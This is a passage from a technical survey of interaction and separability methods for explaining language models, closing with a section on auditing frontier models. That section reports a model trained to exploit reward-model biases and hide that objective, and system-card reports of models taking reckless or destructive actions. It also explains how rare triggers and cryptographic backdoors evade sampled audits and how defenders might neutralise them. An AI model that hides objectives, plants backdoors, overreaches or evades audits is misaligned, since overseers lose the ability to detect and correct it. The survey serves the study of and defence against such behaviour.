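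Flipping 1,000 words one at a time would take too many runs, so SPEX flips groups of words. The sign of a bin then changes if its dominant interaction contains an odd number of the flipped words. Similarly, in an error-correcting code, a receiver tests whether certain groups of bits contain an even number of ones, and uses the failed tests to work out which few bits were corrupted. In SPEX, the few words in the interaction correspond to the corrupted bits. SPEX takes its groups from a standard family of codes called BCH codes, and 50 groups are enough for a prompt of 900 words. The code can correct five errors, counting both the words in the interaction and any signs reversed by noise. With the basic decoder, an interaction of three words therefore leaves room for two wrong signs.

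Some bins contain two large coefficients, so SPEX uses three independent sets of 256 bins. Coefficients that share a bin in one set probably don't in another. After identifying a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from every bin that contains it, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin. SPEX repeats this until it finds no new coefficients.

A 900-word prompt takes 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 runs of the model, where 51 is the original set of masks plus its 50 flipped versions. Prompts of 974 to 1,992 parts take 43,008 runs. Checking every pair of 1,000 parts would take more than ten times as many runs and find only interactions between two parts. But the method can fail without sparsity, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. If a function had 5,000 coefficients of similar size, each bin would contain about 20 of them, and the bin's signs would not identify any single interaction.

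### How much the interactions explain

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 movie reviews and on 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. The parts were words in the reviews and in DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA. The score for a review was the "positive" logit from DistilBERT, a small classifier. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions, and the score measured how well the masked prompt still predicted the model's original answer.

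The next table gives the share of the score's variance that each method predicted over random masks (10,000 per prompt). The additive method gives each part one coefficient, and the pairwise method adds one for every pair of parts. Blanks mark prompts too long for the pairwise method.

| Prompts | Additive | Pairwise | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
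| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | | 0.76 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | | 0.63 |

The additive column comes closest to measuring separability on real prompts. It shows how well a tree with a single additive junction would do, and on most of the question-answering prompts such a tree would miss about half the variance or more. Interactions help everywhere, but they help less on long prompts. SPEX isn't always the best method. On HotpotQA prompts of 16 to 31 sentences, a method that included every group of up to three sentences reached 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX.

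For the longest reviews, SPEX kept an average of 82 coefficients, fewer than the number of words, and left 29 percent of the variance unexplained. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that the vast majority of interactions in language models are close to zero and only a small fraction are fairly large. But many interactions close to zero can add up to a large effect. The evidence supports a weaker form of sparsity than SPEX assumes, with a few strong interactions and a substantial remainder.

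The strong interactions seem to be meaningful. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

### Larger interactions and their subsets

Running a large model tens of thousands of times per prompt takes a lot of compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by using another regularity. Interactions with large coefficients usually contain smaller interactions that also have large coefficients. To test this on movie reviews and captioned images, they removed one part at a time from each of the interactions with the largest coefficients. More than 80 percent of the time, the smaller interaction also had one of the largest coefficients. By this measure, the three-way interaction in "never fails to impress" scores one-third,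 because only one of its three pairs has a nonzero coefficient. The test used DistilBERT and CLIP, which encode text or images but don't generate text, so the 80 percent may not hold for models that do.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits boosted decision trees to the scores. A decision tree, which is unrelated to a separability-and-symmetry tree, makes a prediction by applying a series of tests, such as whether "never" is present and then whether "fails" is. Boosting adds up many such trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. A formula then gives the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees, and about 200 of these coefficients predict the scores about as well as the full set.

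Decision trees suit this kind of structure because they choose their splits greedily. If "never" has some effect alone, a tree is likely to split on it early, and a later split on "fails" can then capture how that word changes the effect. If five words matter only when all five are taken together, no first split looks useful. Butler and his co-authors report that the boosted trees did poorly in simulations with interactions of this sort. The tree converter in KAN 2.0 has a similar weakness, since it misses symmetric groups that contain no smaller symmetric groups.

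Where the regularity holds, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth as many runs, but it was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP. With few runs, ProxySPEX outperformed an additive method, while SPEX often did not.

They also applied the method to the model's internal parts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they took three groups of three layers, with 96 attention heads per group. For each group, they switched off 5,000 random subsets of the heads and measured the model's accuracy each time on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They used the fitted functions to decide which heads to keep and tested the pruned models on the remaining questions. Models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with an additive method or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets.

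*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, an overview by Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), reports that heads in the first three layers contributed almost additively, while interactions mattered more in later layers, mostly between heads in the same layer. Near-additivity among 96 internal variables is encouraging for finding splits inside a model. But the score was an average over 120 questions, and if two heads help each other on some questions and hinder each other on others, their interactions cancel in the average. The heads could therefore look independent even if they interact on every question.

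Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), who develop competing methods, have since tested ProxySPEX. Their paper, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, argues that the time needed to calculate the coefficients grows exponentially with the depth of the trees, so ProxySPEX has to cut the calculation short and loses accuracy. It also argues that even an exact calculation would give the interactions of the fitted trees, not those of the model. Their own method, ProxySHAP, calculates interactions from the trees much faster and can use the leftover errors to estimate what the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX with both few and many runs.

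The correction for missed interactions is practical only for small problems. For interactions among k of n parts, the bound on its random error grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs, so triples among 1,000 parts would need far more than a million runs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 parts. Their comparison also provides little evidence about long prompts, because they calculated exact interactions by trying every subset only for up to 25 parts. For larger problems, they relied on models whose structure allows a shortcut, such as decision trees.

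### What masking does to a prompt

Text full of placeholders is unlike anything most models have trained on. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example in which a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and someone explains its answers by masking the word. Every explanation compares the model's score for the word with its score for the placeholder alone. The model never saw the placeholder in training, so the placeholder's score depends largely on things like the model's random starting weights. Hase and colleagues solved the problem by including masked examples in training, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. But retraining produces a different model, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain the existing one.

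Masking can also bias a model toward one answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give an example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, where masking irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed a model's diagnosis from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. They correct the bias with a linear adjustment of the model's logits, tested on models including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For a single score, however, a linear adjustment multiplies every interaction by the same factor, so it can't separate interactions in the text from those that masking created.

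The masked prompts are also very different from the original. A random mask of a 1,000-word prompt almost always keeps between 450 and 550 words. The faithfulness scores therefore measure how well a method predicts the model's response to half-erased text. They hardly depend on how well it predicts the response to the complete prompt, which people care about most.

Interactions found this way can still carry over to normal text. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model got this wrong 92 percent of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", but replacing them with synonyms such as "tram" made little difference. SPEX found a four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing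 all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This check is convincing, but it covers only one example.

The Fourier calculation needs only two settings for each part of the prompt, and neither has to be a placeholder. A researcher could instead switch each word between the original and a plausible substitute, which keeps the text closer to normal but requires someone to choose the substitutes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, use edited prompts to explain unexpected behavior, but they do not search systematically for interactions.

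Better replacements would not make the results general, because a list of interactions for one prompt covers only masked versions of that prompt. It does not cover even the same sentence with "rarely" in place of "never". Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed the altered trolley problem about as often as GPT-4o mini, but SPEX found different interactions in the two models. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested language models for interactions between personal attributes, and few combinations passed its test. In every model, those that did were concentrated on gender identity and sexual orientation, but the direction of the interaction between the two depended on the prompt.

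### From a list of interactions back to a tree

A list of interactions sometimes contains a tree. If the parts of a prompt fall into several groups that don't interact with each other, the function is additively separable between those groups on that prompt.

Nobody appears to have reported how often real prompts fall into such pieces. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX found an average of 370 coefficients, 37 percent of those possible, which is probably enough to connect all the words. For the longest reviews, 82 interactions of at most five words each could involve no more than 410 words. Most words would then have no effect in the fitted function, and the rest might form several pieces. But a single missed interaction can join two pieces, and the fitted function does not explain 29 percent of the variance.

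Approximate splits are more promising. As in the minimum-cut calculation, the variance lost in a split is the sum of the squared coefficients of the interactions it cuts, so researchers who have the list of interactions can estimate the loss for any split without running the model again. In the three-word example, separating "impress" from the other two words loses 27 percent of the variance, while separating "never" loses 97 percent. The best tree therefore joins "never" to "fails" first and then adds "impress", which is how a reader would group the words.

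Some functions have a simple tree but no short list of interactions. Suppose a score is +1 if most of 21 parts are present and −1 otherwise. The score depends only on the number of parts present, so it has generalized separability, and its tree is one junction with 21 branches. But it has 1,048,576 nonzero Fourier coefficients, one for every group with an odd number of parts. The parts individually explain about 65 percent of the variance, and the rest is spread over the interactions. Gao and colleagues found a bracket-counting circuit of this type, which compares an average with a threshold.

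In a long review, many words may together push a classifier past a threshold. An additive method would then explain about 60 percent of the variance, as it did for the long reviews. Much of the rest would come from interactions too small and numerous for SPEX to find. One could test this by fitting a single curve that converts the additive prediction into the model's score. If the curve explained most of the remaining variance, a tree with one junction would describe these reviews better than any short list of interactions.

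## Whether sentence trees and low-rank splits hold where exact splits fail

A single tree for a whole language model fails when words interact with different words in different texts, and an exact split fails when two groups share more than a little information. Researchers have relaxed both requirements. One approach uses a separate tree for each sentence and passes on a vector (a list of numbers) from each phrase instead of one number. The other keeps one split, between the earlier and later parts of a text, but allows a sum of many separable terms.

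### Phrases with and without their context

*Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to find the sentence tree closest to a transformer's computation. A network that worked exactly as a tree would process "red apples are delicious" by combining "red" and "apples" into one vector and "are" and "delicious" into another, then joining the two vectors. The vector for "red apples" would depend only on those two words, so it would be the same in every sentence.

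In a transformer, the surrounding words usually change that vector. To measure this change, the method first runs the model on the whole sentence and adds up the final vectors of the words in the phrase. It then blocks attention so that these words receive information only from each other, and adds up their vectors again. The distance between the two sums shows how much the phrase depends on its context. The method stores this distance for every run of neighboring words in a table called a chart, and the best tree is the one whose phrases have the smallest total distance.

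Here are made-up distances for the phrases of two and three words in the example.

| Phrase | Distance |
|---|---|
| red apples | 0.05 |
| apples are | 0.40 |
| are delicious | 0.10 |
| red apples are | 0.30 |
| apples are delicious | 0.25 |

Four words in a fixed order can be grouped into five binary trees, each containing two of these phrases. The tree with "red apples" and "are delicious" totals 0.15, and the other four total between 0.35 and 0.70. Single words and the full sentence occur in every tree, so they don't affect the comparison.

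Tree projections relax the symmetry test. Under generalized symmetry, group A affects the output only through h(A), one number computed from A alone. Tree projections also summarize a phrase using the phrase alone, but the summary is a vector, with 512 numbers in the models of Murty and his co-authors. They don't test whether the phrase affects the rest of the sentence only through this vector. Passing that test would show little, because 512 numbers are enough to identify the phrase uniquely.

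### Why neighboring words are easier to search

A sentence of n words has n(n+1)/2 runs of neighboring words, but 2^n − 1 possible groups of words. For 20 words, that is 210 runs and 1,048,575 groups. About 1.8 billion binary trees keep 20 words in order, but a program can find the best one without checking them all. The best tree for a phrase consists of the best trees for its two parts, so the program can start with short phrases and reuse the results for longer ones, which takes on the order of n³ steps. Murty and colleagues used a faster greedy search that cuts the sentence at the point that looks best, then cuts each part the same way, without revising earlier cuts.

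The restriction excludes groups whose words are separated by other words, such as "picked" and "up" in "She picked the mango up", or a name and a later pronoun.

Murty and colleagues also proved that the total distance limits the error of the best tree-structured approximation:

smallest error of any tree-structured network ≤ total distance of the best trees.

The proof uses a tree-structured network that outputs the context-free vector for every phrase. Its error is exactly the total distance, so the best such network has at most that error. The best network's error equals the total distance if the context-free vector is also the best single approximation to the vectors that a phrase has in different sentences. This was roughly true on two of the three datasets tested.

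However, the theorem allows the tree-structured network to be as large as needed, so it could combine vectors by looking up each phrase in a huge table. A small total distance therefore shows that phrases keep nearly the same vectors in different contexts, but not that a simple rule combines those vectors.

### What small encoders learned

The three datasets resemble translation. In COGS, a model turns sentences generated from a grammar into logical formulas. In M-PCFGSET, it carries out nested instructions for rearranging lists, and in GeoQuery, it turns questions about US geography into formal queries. Murty and colleagues trained eight transformers and examined their encoders, which read the input and had two to six layers. They scored each encoder by how much better its best trees were than random ones. This score rose during training for every encoder except the four-layer one on GeoQuery.

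The trees matched the annotated structure less well. The next table gives F1 scores, which measure how many phrases two trees share, with 100 for a perfect match. A right-branching tree splits off the first word, then the next, and so on, a pattern that fits English fairly well.

| Trees | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projections | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Right-branching | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
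| Random | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |

Tree projections beat the right-branching trees only on COGS, and the margin there was small, even though the researchers used the annotated trees to choose the layer at which they began blocking attention.

But a model's own tree needn't match a linguist's. Another experiment tested the trees more directly by adding noise to one word and measuring the change in another word's vector. In six of the eight encoders, the change was larger when the two words were in the same phrase than when they were equally far apart but in different phrases. Random trees showed no such difference. On COGS and GeoQuery, a model's tree score was also a better predictor of how well it handled new combinations of familiar words than its accuracy on ordinary test examples was.

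Training encoders to predict masked words, which is closer to how language models learn, gave a much weaker result. None of the five encoders trained this way moved toward the annotated trees, and only two or three became more tree-like (the paper's text and a figure caption give different counts). Murty and colleagues concluded that such models don't learn tree-structured computations from so little data. GeoQuery has 434 training examples, and COGS has about 24,000.

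The tasks that did produce trees have nested answers, so a model has to work out the nesting to get them right. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mezard and colleagues similarly found that transformers trained on artificial sequences generated by trees can approximate the exact algorithm for such data. Transformers can evidently learn tree-like computation when it helps with a task. Testing whether they learn it from ordinary text requires looking at models trained on a lot of that text.

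### Phrases in pretrained models

Li and Lu (2023), in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*, ran a closely related test on BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in masked words. They scored each phrase using three edits. First, they replaced the phrase with a single mask and measured how much the vectors of the other words changed. Second, they masked everything except the phrase and measured how much the phrase's own vectors changed, much as in tree projections. Third, they moved the phrase to the start or end of the sentence. They then used an exact chart search to find the tree with the best score.

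On annotated newspaper sentences, the smaller BERT model's trees had an F1 score of 49.0, compared with 39.8 for right-branching trees and 43.0 for the best earlier method on the same model. So masked-word training can produce phrase structure if there is enough text, although about half the structure is missing or different. The model's trees scored higher than right-branching trees on prepositional phrases (74 vs. 42) but lower on verb phrases (39 vs. 72).

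Chat models have passed a test that uses only their answers. In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) told ChatGPT that a man named John says "she had" for "She had an idea", and asked what he would say for "We put some orders together". An answer that leaves out "some orders" deletes a complete phrase, unlike one that leaves out "orders together". On one set of English sentences, ChatGPT deleted a complete phrase 87 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for people. On the Chinese versions, ChatGPT did so 43 percent of the time, which was well above chance but far below the 97 percent for people. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 gave broadly similar results in a more general version of the task.

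This shows that the models can use phrase structure when a puzzle requires it, but not that their logits split along phrase boundaries. A model could detect where a phrase ends, and its logits could still depend on interactions between every word in the phrase and the rest of the sentence.

There is also direct evidence against context-free parts. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose pronouns, then added context that in theory should not affect the choice. The answers shifted substantially, and the gender of a pronoun referring to someone else became the best predictor of a model's choice. In 19 to 52 percent of cases, depending on the model, the dependence on context remained after the researchers accounted for the context's effect on each answer separately. A tree that holds for a sentence on its own may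 therefore not hold when another sentence comes before it.

The same difficulty can arise inside a single word. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when Gemma 2 or Aya processes the pieces of a word separately, the sum of their vectors matches the whole word's vector after a linear adjustment. In Llama models, the sum matches only if the model has processed the pieces together. Even the lowest junctions of a Llama tree would then lack context-free parts.

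### Training a model toward trees

If ordinary training produces only partial trees, extra training might complete them. In *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025) added a penalty that encourages a model's vector at the end of each phrase to be independent of its vectors just before and just after the phrase. They trained a 16-layer language model on sentences with parse trees and applied the penalty to two of the eight attention heads in layer 12. The trees they recovered from those heads had an F1 score of 95 on similar text and 88 on the newspaper sentences.

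| Model | Grammar test score | Perplexity, similar text | Perplexity, newspaper text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.9 | 21.6 | 49.1 |
| Trained toward parse trees | 80.0 | 22.3 | 44.6 |

Encouraging trees thus reduced accuracy only slightly on familiar text and helped on less familiar text (lower perplexity is better). The same penalty with random trees left the grammar score at 71.8, so the gain came from real phrase structure. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that models trained with trivial trees, which always branch the same way, do worse than those trained with real parses.

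The benefit was smaller for a model that had already been trained on a large amount of text. Nandi and colleagues continued training Sheared Llama, which has 1.3 billion parameters, with and without the penalty. The grammar score was 85.5 with the penalty and 83.9 without it. They suspect that what a model learns in large-scale training is hard to change.

Even in the 16-layer model, the tree didn't last to the output. The recovered trees were nearly random at layer 1, improved steadily up to layer 12, and were nearly random again by layer 16. Nandi and colleagues conclude that the model builds phrase structure and then predicts the next word from it in some other way. So a model can have a tree in its middle layers without having one from the tokens to the logits, and a black-box test could miss the tree in the middle layers completely.

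### A table of histories and futures

The second relaxation works directly with logits. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, took one piece of text, the history, and followed it with another, the future. They then recorded the logits for the token after that. These logits form a matrix with one row per history h and one column for each pair of a future f and a next token z. The rank r of this matrix is the separation rank for the split between h and the pair (f, z), so r products are enough to write

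logit(z after h and f) = a₁(h) × b₁(f, z) + ... + aᵣ(h) × bᵣ(f, z).

The history affects every later prediction through r numbers, a₁(h) to aᵣ(h), so low rank is also a kind of generalized symmetry, with r numbers in place of one. In theory, splitting a transformer exactly can take an enormous number of terms, but Golowich and his co-authors asked how many are enough for a good approximation.

They studied OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters, and smaller Llama, Gemma and Mamba models. For the main tests, they cut 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from short Wikipedia passages and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future, which gives about five billion logits. Smaller tests on scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and web pages gave similar results.

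Each history and its future came from different passages, so the combined texts mostly make little sense. This lets the two parts vary independently, as the separability tests require, but the history may matter less than it would in a real document.

### How many terms it takes

Any matrix can be written as a sum of products arranged from largest to smallest, and the sizes of these terms are called singular values. In the larger OLMo model, the ith singular value was roughly proportional to 1/i^0.536. When the exponent is above 1/2, as it is here, a fixed number of terms captures any given share of the matrix, however many histories and futures one adds, whereas below 1/2 the number of terms needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the matrix's size.

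Most of the exponents were only slightly above 1/2. Golowich and colleagues found them essentially unchanged across matrix sizes, but they note in their appendix that the exponents tend to fall slightly as the matrix grows. A small decline could take many of them below 1/2, so extrapolating from 10,000 histories to all possible texts is risky.

The researchers also converted the approximate logits back into probabilities and compared them with the model's own. Between 5 and 500 terms, the error fell as a power of the number of terms, and the curve was nearly the same for matrices with up to 16 times fewer entries. A one-term approximation that ignores the history and uses the model's prediction after the future alone did worse than the sums of many terms, so the history matters. But this approximation isn't the best possible single term, so its error doesn't show how badly an exact product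 would do.

The last step of a language model writes each logit as a sum with one term per activation, but this automatically limits the rank only when the future is empty. Even if a single number for each complete text determined all its next-token logits, the numbers for different combinations of history and future could form a table of any rank.

The low rank comes from training. The smaller OLMo model had an exponent of about 0.374 before training, well below the dividing line. The error of the low-rank approximation dropped sharply early in pretraining, then rose slowly toward its final value. Later training apparently adds detail that is harder to compress.

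The rows also seem to reflect meaning. The history closest to one about an airfield in Nigeria was about an air base in Canada. Many relations between rows carried over from one trained model to another, so they are probably not accidents of a particular network.

### Learning a model from its logits

Low rank also makes a model easier to learn. If the rank is exactly r, the model can be reproduced by a simple machine that stores r numbers. For each token it reads, the machine multiplies these numbers by a matrix fixed by the token and possibly its position, then computes the next logits as weighted sums of the result.

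*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, December 2025) proves that an algorithm can learn a close copy of any model with approximately low rank by requesting its logits on chosen texts. The running time is polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size and the text length. Samples of the model's writing aren't enough in general, because even a rank-2 model can contain a pattern that researchers believe no efficient algorithm could learn from samples. Separability tests also rely on being able to choose the inputs.

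Real models don't quite meet the theorem's conditions. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the average error in the logits fell roughly as 1/r^0.1, where r is the number of terms, which is much slower than the theorem requires. At that rate, going from 5 terms to 500 removes only 37 percent of the error, and halving the error takes about a thousand times as many terms. The histories and futures in this test had at most 20 tokens each. Chen and colleagues found that longer blocks of text share more information, so longer texts may well need more terms.

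Golowich and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the algorithm learned to write mostly readable sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

### What is left for a reader

An exact tree lets a reader predict combinations that nobody has tested, and low rank preserves some of this ability. For a single product, as in the rectangle check, one reference row and one reference column determine the whole table. For exact rank r, r suitable rows and r suitable columns do the same. If the matrix of five billion logits had a rank of exactly 500, about 5 percent of its entries would determine all the others. Since the matrix is only approximately low-rank, the predictions hold on average but can be far off for a rare combination of history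 and future.

The terms themselves have no fixed meaning. For example,

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) + ½(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂),

so the same function has two different pairs of terms, and with hundreds of terms there are endlessly many ways to mix them. Someone who hopes that the 17th term stands for the topic or the writer's mood has to explain why that mixture is the right one. The sum also covers only one cut through the text, and doesn't show which words within the history act together.

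Sentence trees have nearly the opposite strengths. A reader can see what a branch contains, such as "red apples." But each sentence needs its own tree, and a junction no longer saves much testing, because testing every combination of ten settings for each of 512 numbers would take 10^512 tests. The guarantee for tree projections also covers only the model's internal vectors, not its logits.

A researcher could combine sentence trees with low-rank splits by measuring the rank at each phrase in the tree. For "red apples", they would try 100 substitute phrases in 100 different contexts, record the model's logits, and count how many terms a low-rank split needs to reproduce them well. If three were enough, the phrase would affect those predictions through about three numbers, few enough to study. Testing every phrase in a 20-word sentence would take about two million runs of the model. The researcher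 would still have to choose the substitutes and contexts, and the result would hold only for those choices.

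## What an auditor of a frontier model could learn from any variant

Auditors of a language model want to know whether it has behavior its developer didn't intend or didn't disclose. They look for hidden objectives, planted triggers, deception, and unsafe behavior in situations too rare for ordinary testing to cover.

### What audits test

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues that tested auditors. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the network that scored its answers during training, then trained it not to reveal this objective. Other teams examined the model with behavioral tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Several teams found the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples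 failed. *AuditBench* (2026) also evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviors.

A tree would have been little help in that experiment. Suppose f is the logit of an honest answer minus the logit of a flattering one. Reversing the sign of f switches which answer the model is more likely to give, but −f has exactly the same tree as f, because sums remain sums, products remain products, and gradients stay on the same lines. Trees are more relevant to triggers and rare situations, where the harm may come from a combination of inputs.

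Developers publish audits of their own new models in system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from 2026, includes a wide-ranging alignment assessment. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of the card, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before it made the model available in agentic tools. The auditors found no coherent harmful goals. But when the model broke rules, interpretability tools regularly detected internal representations of rule-breaking and concealment, even if its written reasoning showed no sign of them.

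Anthropic's automated assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5 found low levels of behavior such as deception and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic reports in the model's card that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

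### Four needs

Ideally, an auditing tool would cover every input, require a practical amount of computation, describe the model faithfully, and give an answer a person can act on. The table compares the variants on these four criteria. The last row covers checking a single split or symmetry that the auditor chose in advance.

| Variant | Inputs covered | Runs of the model | Faithfulness | Use to a person |
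|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tree | All, if someone proves it | 500,501 for sums of 1,000 inputs | Exact, but may be uninformative | Test each branch separately |
| Approximate tree | Sampled inputs, on average | About 4,000 per split | Measured loss | See which groups interact most |
| List of interactions | Masked versions of one prompt | Thousands to tens of thousands | Good on short prompts, partial on long ones | Edit the words listed |
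| Sentence tree | One sentence | About 210 for 20 words | Covers internal vectors, not logits | See which phrases stand alone |
| Low-rank split | Sampled pairs of texts, on average | Up to 100 million | Improves slowly with more terms | Little, since the terms have no fixed meaning |
| Named check | Sampled inputs | Two or four per sample | Direct measurement | Pass or fail the model |

Testing every pair of words in one long prompt takes half a billion tokens, which is manageable, but an audit needs many prompts. Testing 10,000 of them would take 5 trillion tokens, which is on the scale of training a large model. Auditors could run this test on a few important prompts but not on every prompt they try in a day.

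Coverage is the harder problem. Every variant in the table relies on samples unless someone can prove the result from the model's weights.

### One input in a million

Suppose a trigger appears in one input per million, and an auditor tests 100,000 random inputs. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90 percent. The auditor would need about three million inputs for a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. A service that receives 100 million such inputs a day would get about 100 that contain the trigger.

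Separability tests don't improve these odds. Let the trigger consist of one phrase in group A and another in group B, each of which appears independently in one text per thousand. The model's score is

f = g(A) + h(B) + 10 × a × b,

where a is 1 if the first phrase is present and 0 otherwise, and b is the same for the second. With 100,000 runs, the auditor can check 25,000 rectangles. A rectangle contains two settings of each group, so the chance that it includes both phrases is about 0.002 × 0.002, or four in a million. The auditor therefore has about a 90 percent chance of finding a mismatch of exactly zero in all 25,000 rectangles. The function looks perfectly separable on the samples, but it isn't.

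Low rank does not rule out the trigger either. The trigger adds just one product, so it would raise the rank of a rank-500 function to 501 at most.

Derivatives may not help, because a network can compute the last term as

20 × max(0, a + b − 1.5).

The term is 10 when both phrases are present and 0 otherwise. With one phrase or neither, a + b − 1.5 is negative, so small changes to a and b have no effect on the term and all its derivatives are zero. An auditor who can look inside the network has a better chance, because a + b − 1.5 rises from −1.5 to −0.5 when one phrase appears, even though the output doesn't change. An auditor who found this internal variable could identify the trigger one phrase at a time.

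A proof that A and B separate exactly would rule out such a trigger. With 1,000 possible phrases in each group, 2,000 tests would then be enough, instead of a million.

### Backdoors that queries cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone change a model's output with a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are impossible to find with any practical number of queries, however the auditor chooses them.

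In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could build in a backdoor and sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that changes a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan. The bank's spot-checks would show normal accuracy.

The construction uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing a valid signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible. The malicious company treats one part of the application as the message and another part as space for a signature. It adds a signature check that runs alongside the original model. When the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's output.

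The theorem applies to every training procedure, assuming that one-way functions exist, which is enough to build digital signatures. No efficient algorithm that only queries the model can distinguish the backdoored version from the original, and seeing working triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones.

Suppose the original model ignores the digits that the company uses for signatures, so it is trivially separable between those digits and the rest of the application. The backdoored model isn't separable in this way, because a signature is valid only for a particular message. Any efficient query test that reliably distinguished these two cases would detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. Access to derivatives shouldn't change this. If the auditor found an input where the two models' derivatives differed, their outputs would differ nearby, and the auditor would have found an input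 that is computationally infeasible to find.

The theorem concerns a malicious trainer and does not imply that ordinary training produces such mechanisms. Auditors with access to the weights may be able to recognize the signature check, since Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide it, but they still couldn't produce a working trigger. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor can be both impossible to copy and undetectable from the weights.

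A second construction does hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights. It changes only the random numbers used in training, and it is secure if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed, but not transformers. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can copy the trigger.

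### Later replies

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that an attacker who can only label poisoned training data can't get this kind of protection. The argument treats training as learning the trigger rule from labeled examples. If training succeeds, a defender with equally many labeled examples, drawn in the same way, can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either.

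Kaneko tested two secret rules on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was a single position, but both stayed at chance when it was a random key designed to be hard to recover. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly, such as a dishonest developer. It also assumes that the defender has labeled examples of the trigger. An auditor usually has none, and the theorem doesn't help find the first one.

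Auditors might not need to find the backdoor, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs without detecting them. Suppose a program for addition gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, we can choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the results, so that the u's cancel. Each of the three steps fails about 15 percent of the time, so the answer is right more than half the time, and a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right.

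The rectangle check can work in the same way. If the correct score is known to be a sum of an A part and a B part, an auditor can replace the model's output at a suspicious input (a, b) with

f(a, b′) + f(a′, b) − f(a′, b′),

where a′ and b′ are random settings. The median over many settings removes the effect of a trigger that needs both a and b, because the two never appear together. It doesn't remove a trigger contained entirely in a or entirely in b.

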